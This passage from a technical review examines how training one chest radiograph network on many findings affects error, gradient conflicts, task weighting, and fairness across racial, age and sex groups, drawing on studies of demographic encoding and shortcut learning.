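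$$\text{excess risk} \le \frac{c_1 L\, G}{nT} + \frac{c_2 Q \,\sup_h \lVert h(\bar X)\rVert}{n\sqrt{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{nT}}$$

$G$ measures how flexible the encoder is, by how closely its features could follow pure random noise on the training inputs $\bar X$. $L$ and $Q$ limit how sharply the heads can respond to the features, $\sup_h \lVert h(\bar X)\rVert$ is the largest overall size the features can have, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. For many kinds of encoder, both $G$ and the size of the features grow in proportion to $\sqrt{nT}$. The bound then has a simpler shape:

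$$\text{excess risk} \lesssim \frac{C_{\text{encoder}}}{\sqrt{nT}} + \frac{C_{\text{head}}}{\sqrt{n}} + \text{a small term}$$

Each head still learns from only its own $n$ examples, but the encoder learns from all $nT$. With 14 tasks, the encoder's term falls to $1/\sqrt{14}$, or 27%, of its single-task value. This term matters most for a chest radiograph classifier because nearly all the weights are in the encoder. A later paper on dynamical systems, *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026), also divides the dominant term by the square root of the number of tasks, and adds an approximation error that is small only if the tasks need similar features.

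A smaller group could gain more from this than a larger one, because it starts with more variance. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) used a MIMIC-CXR training set with 86,098 images of White patients and 19,934 of Black patients. If a group's share of the encoder error were inversely proportional to the square root of its number of images, the error would be about 2.1 times as large for Black patients. Dividing both errors by $\sqrt{14}$ would not change that ratio but would shrink the difference by almost three quarters. This is only a heuristic, since the theorem gives an upper bound on error and does not distinguish between groups.

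The radiographs also violate the theorem's assumption that each task has its own independent sample. The training set has 110,280 images with 14 labels each, whereas 14 independent samples of that size would contain 1.54 million images. Joint training adds labels but not patients, so the set contains 5,202 Black patients and 1,110 Asian patients under either scheme. Extra labels cannot add anatomy, positioning or equipment that is missing from those patients' images.

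A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that $T$ labels each give noisy evidence about the same feature, with equal variance, and that the errors of any two labels have correlation $\rho$. Averaging the evidence multiplies the variance by

$$\frac{1+(T-1)\rho}{T}$$

If $\rho=0$, this factor is $1/T$, as in the theorem, and if $\rho=1$, the extra labels add nothing. For example, with 14 labels and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 0.35. The 14 labels would then be worth about three independent ones, and the encoder's error would fall to 59% of its single-task value, compared with 27% if the correlation were zero. Some correlation is certain in these datasets, because one report supplies all 14 labels and "No Finding" depends on the others.

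The theorem also bounds only an average over tasks. In an example from Wu and colleagues, joint training on six text classification tasks raised average accuracy from 82.6% to 85.1% but lowered accuracy at classifying questions from 85.7% to 78.7%. Joint training could likewise raise average accuracy on a finding while lowering it for one group of patients.

Fourteen tasks are also far fewer than the number that would guarantee a benefit from joint training. In an example with linear classifiers, Maurer and colleagues put the safe number of tasks at much larger than $K^2 d$, where $K$ is the number of shared features and $d$ the number of input dimensions. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 dimensions, so even with a single shared feature, the safe number is far more than 50,000. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and radiographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel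 count suggests. But Maurer and colleagues also note that if the data have few effective dimensions, joint training is not worth the extra computation. Starting from ImageNet weights further weakens the case for joint training, because pretraining already provides part of what the encoder needs to learn under both schemes.

### Who supplies the positive examples

Joint training also changes which patients' positive examples shape the encoder. Glocker and colleagues trained 14-label networks and published counts by race for two of the labels, pleural effusion and "No Finding". No image can be positive for both, so the counts can be added. Their sample includes only patients recorded as White, Asian or Black, so Black patients make up a larger share of it than of MIMIC-CXR as a whole.

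| Training set and group | Share of images | Share of effusion positives | Share of "No Finding" positives | Share of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, White | 78.1% | 84.6% | 72.9% | 78.1% |
| MIMIC-CXR, Black | 18.1% | 11.4% | 23.3% | 18.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR, Asian | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| CheXpert, Black | 7.3% | 6.0% | 8.6% | 6.4% |

A single-task effusion model on MIMIC-CXR trains on 27,806 positive images, of which 3,172 (11.4%) are of Black patients. Adding "No Finding" brings in 8,030 more positives from Black patients and raises their share of the total to 18.0%. Adding effusion to a "No Finding" model instead lowers their share, from 23.3% to the same 18.0%. Joint training barely changes the share for Asian patients. On CheXpert, where few images carry the "No Finding" label, adding it to an effusion model raises Black patients' share of positives by less than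 half a percentage point.

These counts overstate the change, because negative images train the encoder too. The 8,030 images were already in the effusion model's training set as negatives. A fairer measure weights each image by its error. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input of the sigmoid is $p - y$, the predicted probability minus the label. Early in training, suppose the model gives every image the overall prevalence $\pi$. Each positive then has an error of size $1-\pi$ and each negative an error of size $\pi$. With $n_g^+$ positives and $n_g^-$ negatives in group $g$, the group's share of the total error is

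$$\frac{n_g^+(1-\pi) + n_g^-\,\pi}{2n\pi(1-\pi)}$$

For Black patients in MIMIC-CXR, this share is 15.9% with effusion alone, 19.5% with "No Finding" alone, and 17.8% with both. Adding "No Finding" to an effusion model raises their share by about 2 percentage points, compared with the almost 7 points suggested by counting only positives. Adding the other 12 labels would change the share again.

Whether the extra labels help also depends on which features the encoder learns from them. Features that separate healthy from diseased lungs in Black patients should help somewhat in detecting effusion in those patients. However, 40% of the training images of Black patients are labelled "No Finding", compared with 29% for White patients, so the encoder could also learn from these labels to use race as a cue.

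### When findings pull the encoder in different directions

Each training step moves the encoder's weights against the gradient of the loss, which is a sum over groups as well as findings:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{t}\lambda_t \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, u_{t,g}$$

Here $u_{t,g}$ is the average gradient for finding $t$ over the $n_g$ images of group $g$. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the group's loss on that finding by approximately

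$$\Delta L_{t,g} \approx -\eta \; u_{t,g}\cdot \nabla_\theta L$$

The loss falls if the two vectors point in broadly the same direction and rises if they point in broadly opposite directions. Each group contributes to the gradient in proportion to its size, so a small group has little influence on the direction of the step.

Suppose an encoder has two weights, group A supplies 90% of the images and group B 10%. For finding 1 the average gradients are $(2, 0)$ in group A and $(1, 2)$ in group B, so the total gradient is $0.9\,(2,0) + 0.1\,(1,2) = (1.9,\ 0.2)$. Group B needs the second weight to change, but hardly affects the total. Following this gradient still helps both groups. Now add a finding 2 whose gradient is $(0, -2)$ in both groups. With equal weights on the two findings, the joint gradient is $(1.9, -1.8)$. A step of 0.01 has these effects on the loss for finding 1:

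| Training | Change in loss, group A | Change in loss, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 1 alone | −0.038 | −0.023 |
| Findings 1 and 2 | −0.038 | +0.017 |
| Findings 1 and 2, with PCGrad | −0.042 | +0.018 |
| Findings 1 and 2, with finding 2's gradient reversed | −0.038 | −0.063 |

Adding finding 2 does not change performance for group A but worsens it for group B. If finding 2 had the opposite gradient, $(0, 2)$, adding it would help group B almost three times as much as training on finding 1 alone. Sharing a network can therefore widen or narrow a gap, depending on whether training on the added finding changes the network in ways that help the smaller group.

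PCGrad is a standard remedy for conflicting gradients. When two tasks' gradients point in opposing directions, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. It does not help group B in the example because it compares the findings' total gradients, which hardly conflict (the cosine of the angle between them is −0.10). Group B's own gradient on finding 1 conflicts strongly with finding 2's gradient (cosine −0.89). A method that works on whole findings can therefore miss a conflict confined to a small group.

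After a bad training step, later steps can still find weights that suit both findings in both groups if the encoder has spare capacity. The conflict persists if the encoder is too small or training stops early. Wu and colleagues studied linear models with squared loss, including the case closest to radiographs, where every task has the same inputs but different labels. In that case, a small shared layer keeps the directions that account for the most weighted variation in the labels, counting only variation that the inputs can predict. A rare finding adds little to that variation, as would a sign of disease that appears only in a small group. The result does not extend to networks with nonlinear layers, so it is only a guide to what DenseNet-121 would do.

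### Weighting the findings

Common findings can also dominate the gradient. Mohamed and colleagues count 19,894 images with infiltration in the NIH data and 227 with a hernia. If a model starts by predicting each finding's prevalence, its errors on infiltration add up to about 72 times those on hernia. The weights $\lambda_t$ are meant to correct such imbalances. In the two-finding example, lowering the weight on finding 2 from 1 to below 0.575 would stop group B's loss from rising.

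Elaborate weighting has done little to improve average performance on chest radiographs. Achituve and colleagues compared equal weights with 12 other ways of combining the findings. Equal weights raised the AUROC by an average of 14.6% relative to their separate models for each finding. Only their own method (15.0%) and one that sets weights by how fast each loss is falling (14.8%) did better. PCGrad reached 13.4%, and drawing new random weights at every step reached 11.7%. Hernia gained a great deal from equal weights despite its tiny share of the gradient. Conflict between whole findings therefore does not seem to be a major obstacle on this dataset, though conflicts within small groups could still go unnoticed. Achituve and colleagues mention that their method, like other popular ones, may fail on rare or atypical examples.

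A poorly chosen weighting rule can also favour the wrong findings. *DeepChest* adjusts each finding's weight after every epoch (a pass through the training data) to help findings that the network learns slowly. It multiplies the weight by a factor such as 1.1 if the finding's accuracy is below the average over findings, and otherwise divides it by a factor such as 1.05. But accuracy is high for any rare finding, since a model that never reports a hernia is right 99.8% of the time. The rule would therefore tend to lower the weight of hernia and raise that of infiltration, the most common finding. After ten epochs, infiltration's weight would be more than four times hernia's, unless it reached the cap first. If a small group's disease mostly has rare labels, the rule would put that group at a disadvantage.

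Mohamed and colleagues present their results as a large improvement on earlier methods, but their main table compares their accuracies with other papers' AUROCs. For example, its figures for Achituve and colleagues' method are identical to the AUROCs in the paper that introduced it. When Mohamed and colleagues compared *DeepChest* directly with PCGrad, average accuracy was 92.6% for *DeepChest* and 92.7% for PCGrad. The main benefit of *DeepChest* was speed, as it took 34 minutes per epoch, compared with 102 for PCGrad.

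How findings are weighted in training may matter more when some labels are unreliable. Wu and colleagues took ten random pairs of findings from the NIH data and randomized 20% of the labels for one finding in each pair. A scheme that gives less weight to noisy tasks raised the average AUROC by 1.0 percentage point over equal weights. With clean labels and all 14 findings, the gain was 0.4 points. Petersen and colleagues cite evidence that label errors in standard chest radiograph datasets are most common in the oldest group. Errors in one finding's labels for elderly patients could therefore damage features that a shared network needs for other findings in the same patients, which cannot happen when each finding has its own encoder.

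### Experiments on worst-group accuracy

The most direct test of whether multitask training helps the worst-served group comes from outside medicine. In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) added a task to a classifier and measured its accuracy in the group where accuracy was lowest. The network had to fill in hidden parts of its input, as it had during pretraining, rather than predict a second diagnosis or a demographic attribute.

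The image dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training pictures of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most water birds appear over water, so a model can use the background as a shortcut. The text datasets are MultiNLI, labeled for whether one sentence follows from another, and CivilComments, labeled for whether an online comment is toxic. In CivilComments, the groups combine toxicity with the identities a comment mentions, such as "female" or "Muslim". Because each group contains only toxic or only non-toxic comments, worst-group accuracy is the lowest true positive or true negative rate of any subgroup.

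The loss had three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \alpha_{\text{aux}}L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \alpha_{\text{reg}}\big(\lVert h_{\text{main}}\rVert_1 + \lVert h_{\text{aux}}\rVert_1\big)$$

The last part penalizes the absolute size of the shared features just before the heads, which limits the capacity of the encoder. The motivation came from a toy problem with one "core" feature that determines the label and one "spurious" feature that merely tends to accompany it. The core feature has variance 0.6 and the spurious one 0.1, so an ordinary classifier prefers the less noisy spurious one. Reconstruction has the opposite preference. If both features have mean ±1 and the added noise has variance 1, the best weight for recovering a feature with variance $\sigma^2$ is

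$$w = \frac{\sigma^2 + 1}{\sigma^2 + 2}$$

This value is 0.62 for the core feature and 0.52 for the spurious one. When Kulkarni and colleagues kept the shared layer small, adding reconstruction raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 94%. With a large shared layer, adding reconstruction lowered it from 48% to zero. The large layer had room for both features, so the classifier could keep using the spurious one.

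The effects were smaller on real data. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds, on Waterbirds and a 5% sample of CivilComments. "Average" and "worst group" refer to the validation accuracy used to choose the model.

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main task only | 80.1 | 85.4 | 51.6 | 67.4 |
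| With penalty | 82.0 | 86.4 | 51.6 | 66.3 |
| With reconstruction | 80.1 | 85.3 | 58.3 | 68.5 |
| With both | 83.3 | 87.5 | 53.7 | 69.4 |

Plain multitask training did not help on Waterbirds. Combining reconstruction with the penalty was the only approach that beat the main task alone in all four columns, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Many of these differences are within the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of up to 6.6 points. In the third column, adding the penalty to reconstruction lowered accuracy by almost 5 points. Choosing the model by worst-group accuracy helped more than any added task, improving the main task alone by 5 points on Waterbirds and 16 on CivilComments.

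The combined method also did better than ordinary training on the full text datasets, scoring 68.2% against 61.3% on CivilComments and 69.7% against 67.6% on MultiNLI. GroupDRO, which uses group labels during training, scored 69.9% on CivilComments, 78.0% on MultiNLI and 93.9% on Waterbirds, where it was more than 6 points above the multitask model.

Pretraining was essential. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained from random weights on Waterbirds and chose models by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 4.5% for ordinary training and 1.7% for the combined method. They suggest that the dataset was too small to learn reconstruction, so the added task could not guide the encoder. When they chose models by worst-group accuracy instead, the combined method reached 12.0% from random weights, compared with 49.9% for a method that trains a second model with more weight on the examples the first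 one got wrong.

Like the networks in these experiments, chest radiograph networks usually start from pretrained weights. The main difference is the added task. Reconstruction helped in the toy problem because it favoured the feature that the classifier neglected, but adding a second finding does not generally do this. If age is correlated with both effusion and cardiomegaly, training on both could make the network rely more on age-related features as a shortcut. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (2022) found that multitask models are more prone than single-task ones to rely on non-causal information from other tasks. Radiograph datasets are also more than 20 times as large as Waterbirds, and standard multi-label training does not include a penalty on the shared features.

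No later study appears to have repeated these experiments with several diagnoses as the tasks. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) examined fine-tuning and worst-group accuracy again, but without multitask training. It disputes any general rule that larger models help or hurt the worst group, and found that results depended strongly on how developers balance the classes. Joint training gives developers fewer ways to do this. A developer training a model only for effusion can sample positive and negative images equally often. In a 14-label model, the same sampling would change the balance of the other 13 findings, so the developer has to reweight the loss for each finding instead.

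## How joint training changes the use of demographic information

Training one network on several findings can change how strongly it encodes age, sex and race, and how much each prediction depends on them. This dependence is not necessarily an error when a finding is more common in one group, because using group membership then makes predictions more accurate and better calibrated. However, it also creates a gap in true positive rate (TPR) between groups.

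### A calibrated model with unequal error rates

In the MIMIC-CXR training set of Glocker and colleagues, the effusion label is positive for 27% of the images of White patients and 16% of those of Black patients. Suppose that the images give equally good evidence in both groups. Let $s$ be the evidence in one image, normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 if there is no effusion and mean 2 if there is. The AUROC is then 0.92 in each group. If $\pi_g$ is the prevalence in group $g$, Bayes' rule gives the probability $p$ of an effusion:

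$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g} + 2s - 2$$

With a probability threshold of 0.3, a patient from the group with lower prevalence needs stronger evidence for a positive call:

| Model | Prevalence in group | Evidence needed | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses group membership | 27% | 1.07 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Uses group membership | 16% | 1.41 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Ignores group membership | Either | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

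The model that uses group membership is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it has a TPR gap of 10 percentage points. The other model applies the overall prevalence of 25% to everyone and satisfies equalized odds, but its score of 0.30 corresponds to a true risk of 32% in one group and about 20% in the other. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes this as a general problem called infra-marginality, in which error rates at a common threshold are poor evidence of discrimination because they depend on the whole distribution of risk in a group.

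Whether a hospital should want the calibrated model depends on why the prevalence differs between groups. The 16% prevalence might reflect younger patients or different reasons for taking the X-ray, but it might also reflect effusions that radiologists missed. The difference also varies between hospitals. In CheXpert, the prevalence is 41% for White patients and 33% for Black patients, a log-odds difference of 0.34. The difference in MIMIC-CXR is 0.66, so a model that learned its adjustment there would overcorrect on CheXpert.

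Ordinary training tends towards the calibrated model even when nobody gives it the group labels. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that the calibration gap in group $g$ satisfies

$$\text{calibration gap}_g \le 2\sqrt{\frac{L(f)-L^*}{\kappa\,\Pr(A=g)}}$$

Here $L(f)$ is the model's true loss, $L^*$ is the loss of the best predictor that sees both the image and the group, and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the loss function. A companion result is that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the groups' average scores differ by at least a constant minus a term proportional to $\sqrt{L(f)-L^*}$. This constant is positive if prevalence differs between the groups and the diagnosis remains uncertain. As the loss approaches its minimum, the model must therefore move towards calibration and away from equal average scores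 for patients with the same diagnosis.

If joint training produces a better effusion model, that improvement alone could explain a larger TPR gap for effusion. The bound is looser for smaller groups, so their calibration is less certain. It is about twice as loose for a group with 18% of the images as for one with 78%.

### Two opposing predictions for a shared encoder

Joint training may strengthen the encoding of age, because age helps to predict many findings. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, measured the correlation between age and each label. In MIMIC-CXR it was 0.24 for effusion, 0.22 for cardiomegaly, 0.18 for edema and 0.10 for pneumonia, but zero for pneumothorax. When a cue predicts a label weakly, the most it can reduce the cross-entropy is roughly proportional to the square of their correlation. By this rough measure, age can reduce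 the summed loss for the 13 labels other than "No Finding" by four times as much as it can reduce the loss for effusion alone, and it cannot reduce the loss for pneumothorax alone. A pneumothorax head on a shared encoder should therefore have access to more information about age than a single-task pneumothorax model.

A related argument applies to any attribute. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023), Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues simulated two groups with different disease rates and guessed each patient's group from the disease labels alone. These guesses became more accurate as the number of labels increased. Any model that predicts those labels accurately must carry the same information about the group. Removing this information completely would force the model to make positive predictions equally often in both groups. With prevalences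 of 27% and 16%, the two groups' error rates would then add up to at least 11 percentage points.

However, the simulation probably exaggerates the effect for race, because it drew disease rates at random between 10% and 90%. In the training data of Glocker and colleagues, the effusion label and the "No Finding" label each separate Black from White patients with an AUROC of only 0.56, and together they reach 0.58.

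The opposite prediction is that joint training weakens cues that help with only one finding. Such a cue reduces only one term of the joint loss, whereas features that detect fluid in the chest reduce several. If the encoder's capacity is limited, the more widely useful features should displace the cue. Sex is a plausible example, since its strongest correlation with any of the 13 labels in MIMIC-CXR was −0.07. The two predictions are compatible if joint training strengthens the encoding of age but weakens or barely changes the encoding of sex.

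Stronger encoding need not mean more use, because each head has its own weights. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between two groups' average features among patients with the same label for finding $t$. Before the sigmoid, the head's output then differs between the groups by an average of

$$\text{offset}_t = w_t \cdot \delta_t$$

A probe measures how easily a new head can tell the groups apart, which depends on $\delta_t$ and on how much the features vary within each group. The disease prediction depends on $\delta_t$ only through $w_t$. In the example above, a calibrated effusion head needs an offset of 0.66 towards the White group. "No Finding" is more common among Black patients (40% against 29%), so its head needs an offset of 0.49 in the other direction. Both heads could use the same race feature with weights of opposite sign, and the head for a finding that is equally common in both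 groups could give that feature no weight.

### Reading race from a network trained on 14 findings

Glocker and colleagues tested how much can be inferred from encoding. They froze their 14-label encoder and fitted a new last layer to predict race or sex, a probe that they call the supervised prediction layer information test, or SPLIT. They ran the same test on an encoder trained only on White patients and on two encoders that had never learned from radiographs. These are the AUROCs for identifying each racial group on CheXpert:

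| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 findings, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 14 findings, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race was no easier to predict from image features after training on 14 findings than after training on everyday photographs. Sex prediction reached AUROCs above 0.90 with the ImageNet encoder and both disease encoders. Joint training therefore does not seem to have added much demographic information beyond what general-purpose image features already provide. The comparison did not include an encoder trained on a single finding, which might have retained more or less of this information.

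SPLIT also doesn't show whether the disease heads use the demographic information that the new head can extract. A positive result is necessary for such use but not sufficient. For example, suppose each object has two features, and its color depends on their sum while its shape depends on their difference. A head trained on the features of a color classifier could then identify shape perfectly, although shape has nothing to do with color.

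Results for newer encoders are similar. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of privacy leaks, reports an AUROC for predicting race on CheXpert of 0.78 with the radiograph encoder RAD-DINO and 0.76 with DINOv2, which is trained on natural images.

Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, found much weaker encoding of race in a multi-label DenseNet-121, with an AUROC of 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert. They used only frontal images, one per patient, and randomly rotated and flipped them during training. They also included Hispanic patients as a fourth group. Any of these choices could explain the lower AUROCs, so studies that differ in them are a poor basis for comparing how strongly single-task and multitask models encode race.

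Sutariya and Petersen also trained networks on images with everything outside the lungs masked out. On CheXpert, this lowered the AUROC for predicting race from 0.62 to 0.57, but the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups hardly changed (from 0.078 to 0.079), and diagnosis got worse. Cropping the image to a box around the lungs lowered the AUROC for race less, to 0.59, but the diagnostic gap narrowed to 0.068. These differences are small, but they do not follow the correlation between encoding and gaps that Yang and colleagues found in single-task models.

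### Adding race and sex heads, and balancing the test set

Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. They call this network "multitask" and the network with 14 disease labels "single task". Adding demographic heads shows what happens to disease predictions when an encoder certainly contains information about race, though it is a different intervention from adding findings.

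Adding the extra heads barely changed the AUROCs for disease. On CheXpert, they fell from 0.87 to 0.86 for both "No Finding" and effusion. On MIMIC-CXR, they stayed at 0.85 for "No Finding" and 0.90 for effusion. Race and sex became much easier to predict than from the frozen disease encoder, with AUROCs higher by an average of about 0.17 and 0.07. In the jointly trained network's features, the direction of greatest variation separated the sexes, the second separated diseases, and the third and fourth mainly separated racial groups. Glocker and colleagues took these separate directions, together with the nearly unchanged disease AUROCs, as a sign that race and sex contribute little to detecting disease.

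Error rates, unlike AUROC, reflect a shift in one group's scores, and they suggest a different interpretation. The table gives these rates for White and Black patients in MIMIC-CXR, with the threshold set for an overall FPR of 0.20. The calculated row uses the normal curves from the earlier example, separated to match the network's AUROC, and assumes that the model makes full use of the difference in prevalence.

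| White / Black | Effusion TPR | Effusion FPR | "No Finding" TPR | "No Finding" FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 findings | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.19 / 0.25 |
| 14 findings, balanced test set | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.20 / 0.21 |
| 14 findings, race and sex | 0.86 / 0.74 | 0.23 / 0.11 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.27 |
| Calculated, full use of prevalence | 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.18 / 0.28 |

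Adding race and sex heads widened the gaps for both findings and brought the rates close to the calculated ones. For effusion, the TPR gap grew from 5 to 12 points. The 95% confidence intervals for the TPR of Black patients do not overlap (0.77 to 0.81 without the heads, 0.71 to 0.76 with them). On CheXpert, where prevalence differs less, the heads lowered the TPR of Black patients only from 0.71 to 0.69.

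One would expect this pattern if stronger encoding of race made it easier for the disease heads to use differences in prevalence. But the intervals reflect only the choice of test images, and chance in training can also make the gaps of two networks differ. The calculation also does not account for age, and Black patients in MIMIC-CXR are younger on average than White patients (61 versus 66).

Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images so that the racial groups were equal in size and matched in age and disease prevalence. This balanced test set helps separate the effects of age and race. Changing the share of sick patients cannot by itself change the TPR or FPR at a fixed threshold, because each is calculated only among patients with the same label. Matching ages can change both rates, and so can changing the mix of diseases among sick patients.

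The gaps mostly disappeared for "No Finding". On CheXpert, the FPR for Black patients fell from 0.23 to 0.20, the same as for the other two racial groups. Much of the original gap therefore came from the makeup of the test set. The gaps remained for effusion. On MIMIC-CXR, Black patients had a lower TPR and FPR than White patients but a slightly higher AUROC (0.90 against 0.89), which suggests a shift in scores rather than worse detection. On CheXpert, their AUROC was lower as well (0.85 against 0.87), so detection may be worse there.

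Glocker and colleagues also tested each disease network on the other hospital's images and found similar gaps. They suggest that the composition of the test sets caused the gaps. Another possible explanation for the effusion gaps is that both networks learned the same adjustment, since effusion is less common among Black patients in both datasets.

### Measuring use directly

A more direct way to measure a model's use of demographic information is to remove that information from the features and see how much disease prediction worsens. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, did this with three encoders on NIH ChestX-ray14. The encoders stayed frozen, whereas shortcut testing retrains the network with a demographic head. Sharma found the directions in feature space that separate men from women and patients over 60 from younger ones, removed them, and fitted a new linear disease classifier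 to what remained.

For effusion and cardiomegaly, removing age and sex lowered the AUROC by between 0.013 and 0.026. This could be because age and sex predict the diagnosis in these data, or because the disease changes the image in some of the same ways as aging. To tell which, Sharma paired each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age and repeated the test. After subtracting the loss expected from removing two arbitrary directions, the remaining loss was within 0.001 of zero, well below the 0.005 that the test can reliably detect. Matching on age alone had left a small loss for cardiomegaly, which disappeared after matching on sex too.

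Sharma concludes that the classifiers used age and sex as shortcuts, but a calibrated model would behave the same way in the prevalence example. The sick patients in this sample averaged 51 years old and the healthy ones 46, so a model that used age was relying on a real association. The result shows that age and sex affected the predictions, but it does not show whether that effect would be harmful at another hospital.

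How strongly an encoder represented age did not predict how much a disease classifier relied on it. RAD-DINO encoded age best but had the smallest loss for cardiomegaly after age matching. On retinal photographs, DINOv2 had the largest loss on one dataset and the smallest on another. Sharma attributes this to the relation between age and disease in the classifier's training data. If so, a shared encoder would provide information about age, but the labels for each finding would largely determine how that finding's head uses it.

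### Adding a finding that lacks the shortcut

Jabbour and colleagues ran the closest test of the displacement prediction. They studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure and trained networks to detect congestive heart failure. To create a shortcut, they selected training patients so that heart failure coincided perfectly with an attribute, such as being at least 63 years old or being female. In the test set of 111 patients, the attribute and the disease were uncorrelated, so a network that had learned the attribute instead of the disease would do badly.

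They compared several ways of training. Two began from an encoder pretrained on all 14 labels of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. A third added a stage of training on pneumonia alone, in patients from their own hospital, where pneumonia was not correlated with the attribute. They also trained one network jointly on pneumonia and heart failure, with the shortcut present only for heart failure. The table shows the AUROC for heart failure under each shortcut:

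| Training | Age | Sex | Body mass index | Race | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure only, all layers | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Same, after 14-label pretraining | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Pneumonia and heart failure jointly | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Last layer only, on 14-label encoder | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Last layer only, after 14 labels and then pneumonia | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

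With the age shortcut, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Two-thirds of that gain came from the frozen 14-label encoder, which had already reached 0.78 before the stage that trained on pneumonia, the finding without the shortcut. For race, the encoder accounted for the whole gain. It helped even though nearly all of its labels correlate with age, probably because it had not been trained on the artificial, perfect correlation in the skewed data. When Jabbour and colleagues trained all layers of the same encoder on that data, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for age and from 0.74 to 0.61 for body mass index.

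Joint training did better than ordinary training on heart failure alone for every attribute. This supports the idea that learning a second finding can displace a shortcut that helps only with the first. The comparison is imperfect because it is unclear whether the joint network started from the 14-label encoder. Compared with the network that did start from that encoder, the joint network was better for four attributes and worse for sex. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.1 on either side, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

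The frozen encoder with the pneumonia stage did better than joint training for age, sex and body mass index, by 0.08 each. Jabbour and colleagues explain that a jointly trained encoder can still learn the shortcut for heart failure alongside the features that pneumonia needs, so joint training only partly displaces the shortcut.

A further experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that displacement should fail when the other task is also strongly correlated with the shortcut. They blurred the images slightly with one of two filters and made the filter a shortcut for heart failure. They then varied how strongly pneumonia correlated with the same filter, pretrained on pneumonia, and retrained only the last layer for heart failure. The pretraining helped when pneumonia was nearly uncorrelated with an easily detected filter. When the correlation approached 1 or −1, performance fell almost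 to that of ordinary training. This was pretraining rather than joint training, but the result plausibly carries over. Adding cardiomegaly to an effusion model is unlikely to displace age, because both findings are more common in older patients.

### Whether the gap arises in the encoder or the head

If the offset $w_t \cdot \delta_t$ causes a gap, a new head could shrink the gap without changing the encoder. Two studies replaced the heads of networks trained on many findings.

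Moukheiber, Mahindre and colleagues (2023), in *Looking Beyond What You See*, trained a network on MIMIC-CXR to predict 14 labels, froze it, and trained new final layers. They divided patients into eight groups by race (White or non-White), insurance and income. They measured the performance gap as the larger of two differences across the groups, between the highest and lowest true positive rates or between the highest and lowest false positive rates, averaged over the labels.

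| Last layer | Average AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.786 | 0.424 |
| Retrained on an unbalanced sample | 0.780 | 0.381 |
| Retrained on equal numbers from each group | 0.781 | 0.368 |
| Same, with a fairness penalty | 0.776 | 0.322 |

Balancing the groups lowered the gap by only 0.013 more than retraining on an unbalanced sample. Even with the penalty, three-quarters of the original gap remained, and accuracy weighted for class imbalance fell from 0.644 to 0.605. Much of the remaining gap could be noise rather than an effect of the encoder. If the 2,500 test images were divided equally among the eight groups, a finding as rare as pneumothorax (3.4% of images) would have about 11 positives in each. Even if the true TPR were 0.5 in every group, the difference between the highest and lowest measured TPRs would average about 0.44 by chance alone.

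The penalty also differs slightly from equalized odds because it divides each group's errors by all of the group's images, not by the number of positive or negative ones. At prevalences of 27% and 16%, two groups that each have 20% of their effusions missed would have penalized rates of 5.4% and 3.2%, so the penalty would push the model away from equal TPRs.

In *From Detection to Mitigation*, presented at a 2026 conference, Mottez, Fay and colleagues replaced the last layer of a DenseNet-121 pretrained on CheXpert with gradient-boosted trees, which are decision trees added one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones. They fitted a separate set of trees for cardiomegaly, lung opacity, edema and effusion. A linear probe predicted sex, age and race from the frozen features with AUROCs of 0.93, 0.82 and 0.77. With the original last layer, the average gaps in area under the precision-recall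 curve were 1.6 points for sex, 4.1 for age and 8.7 for race.

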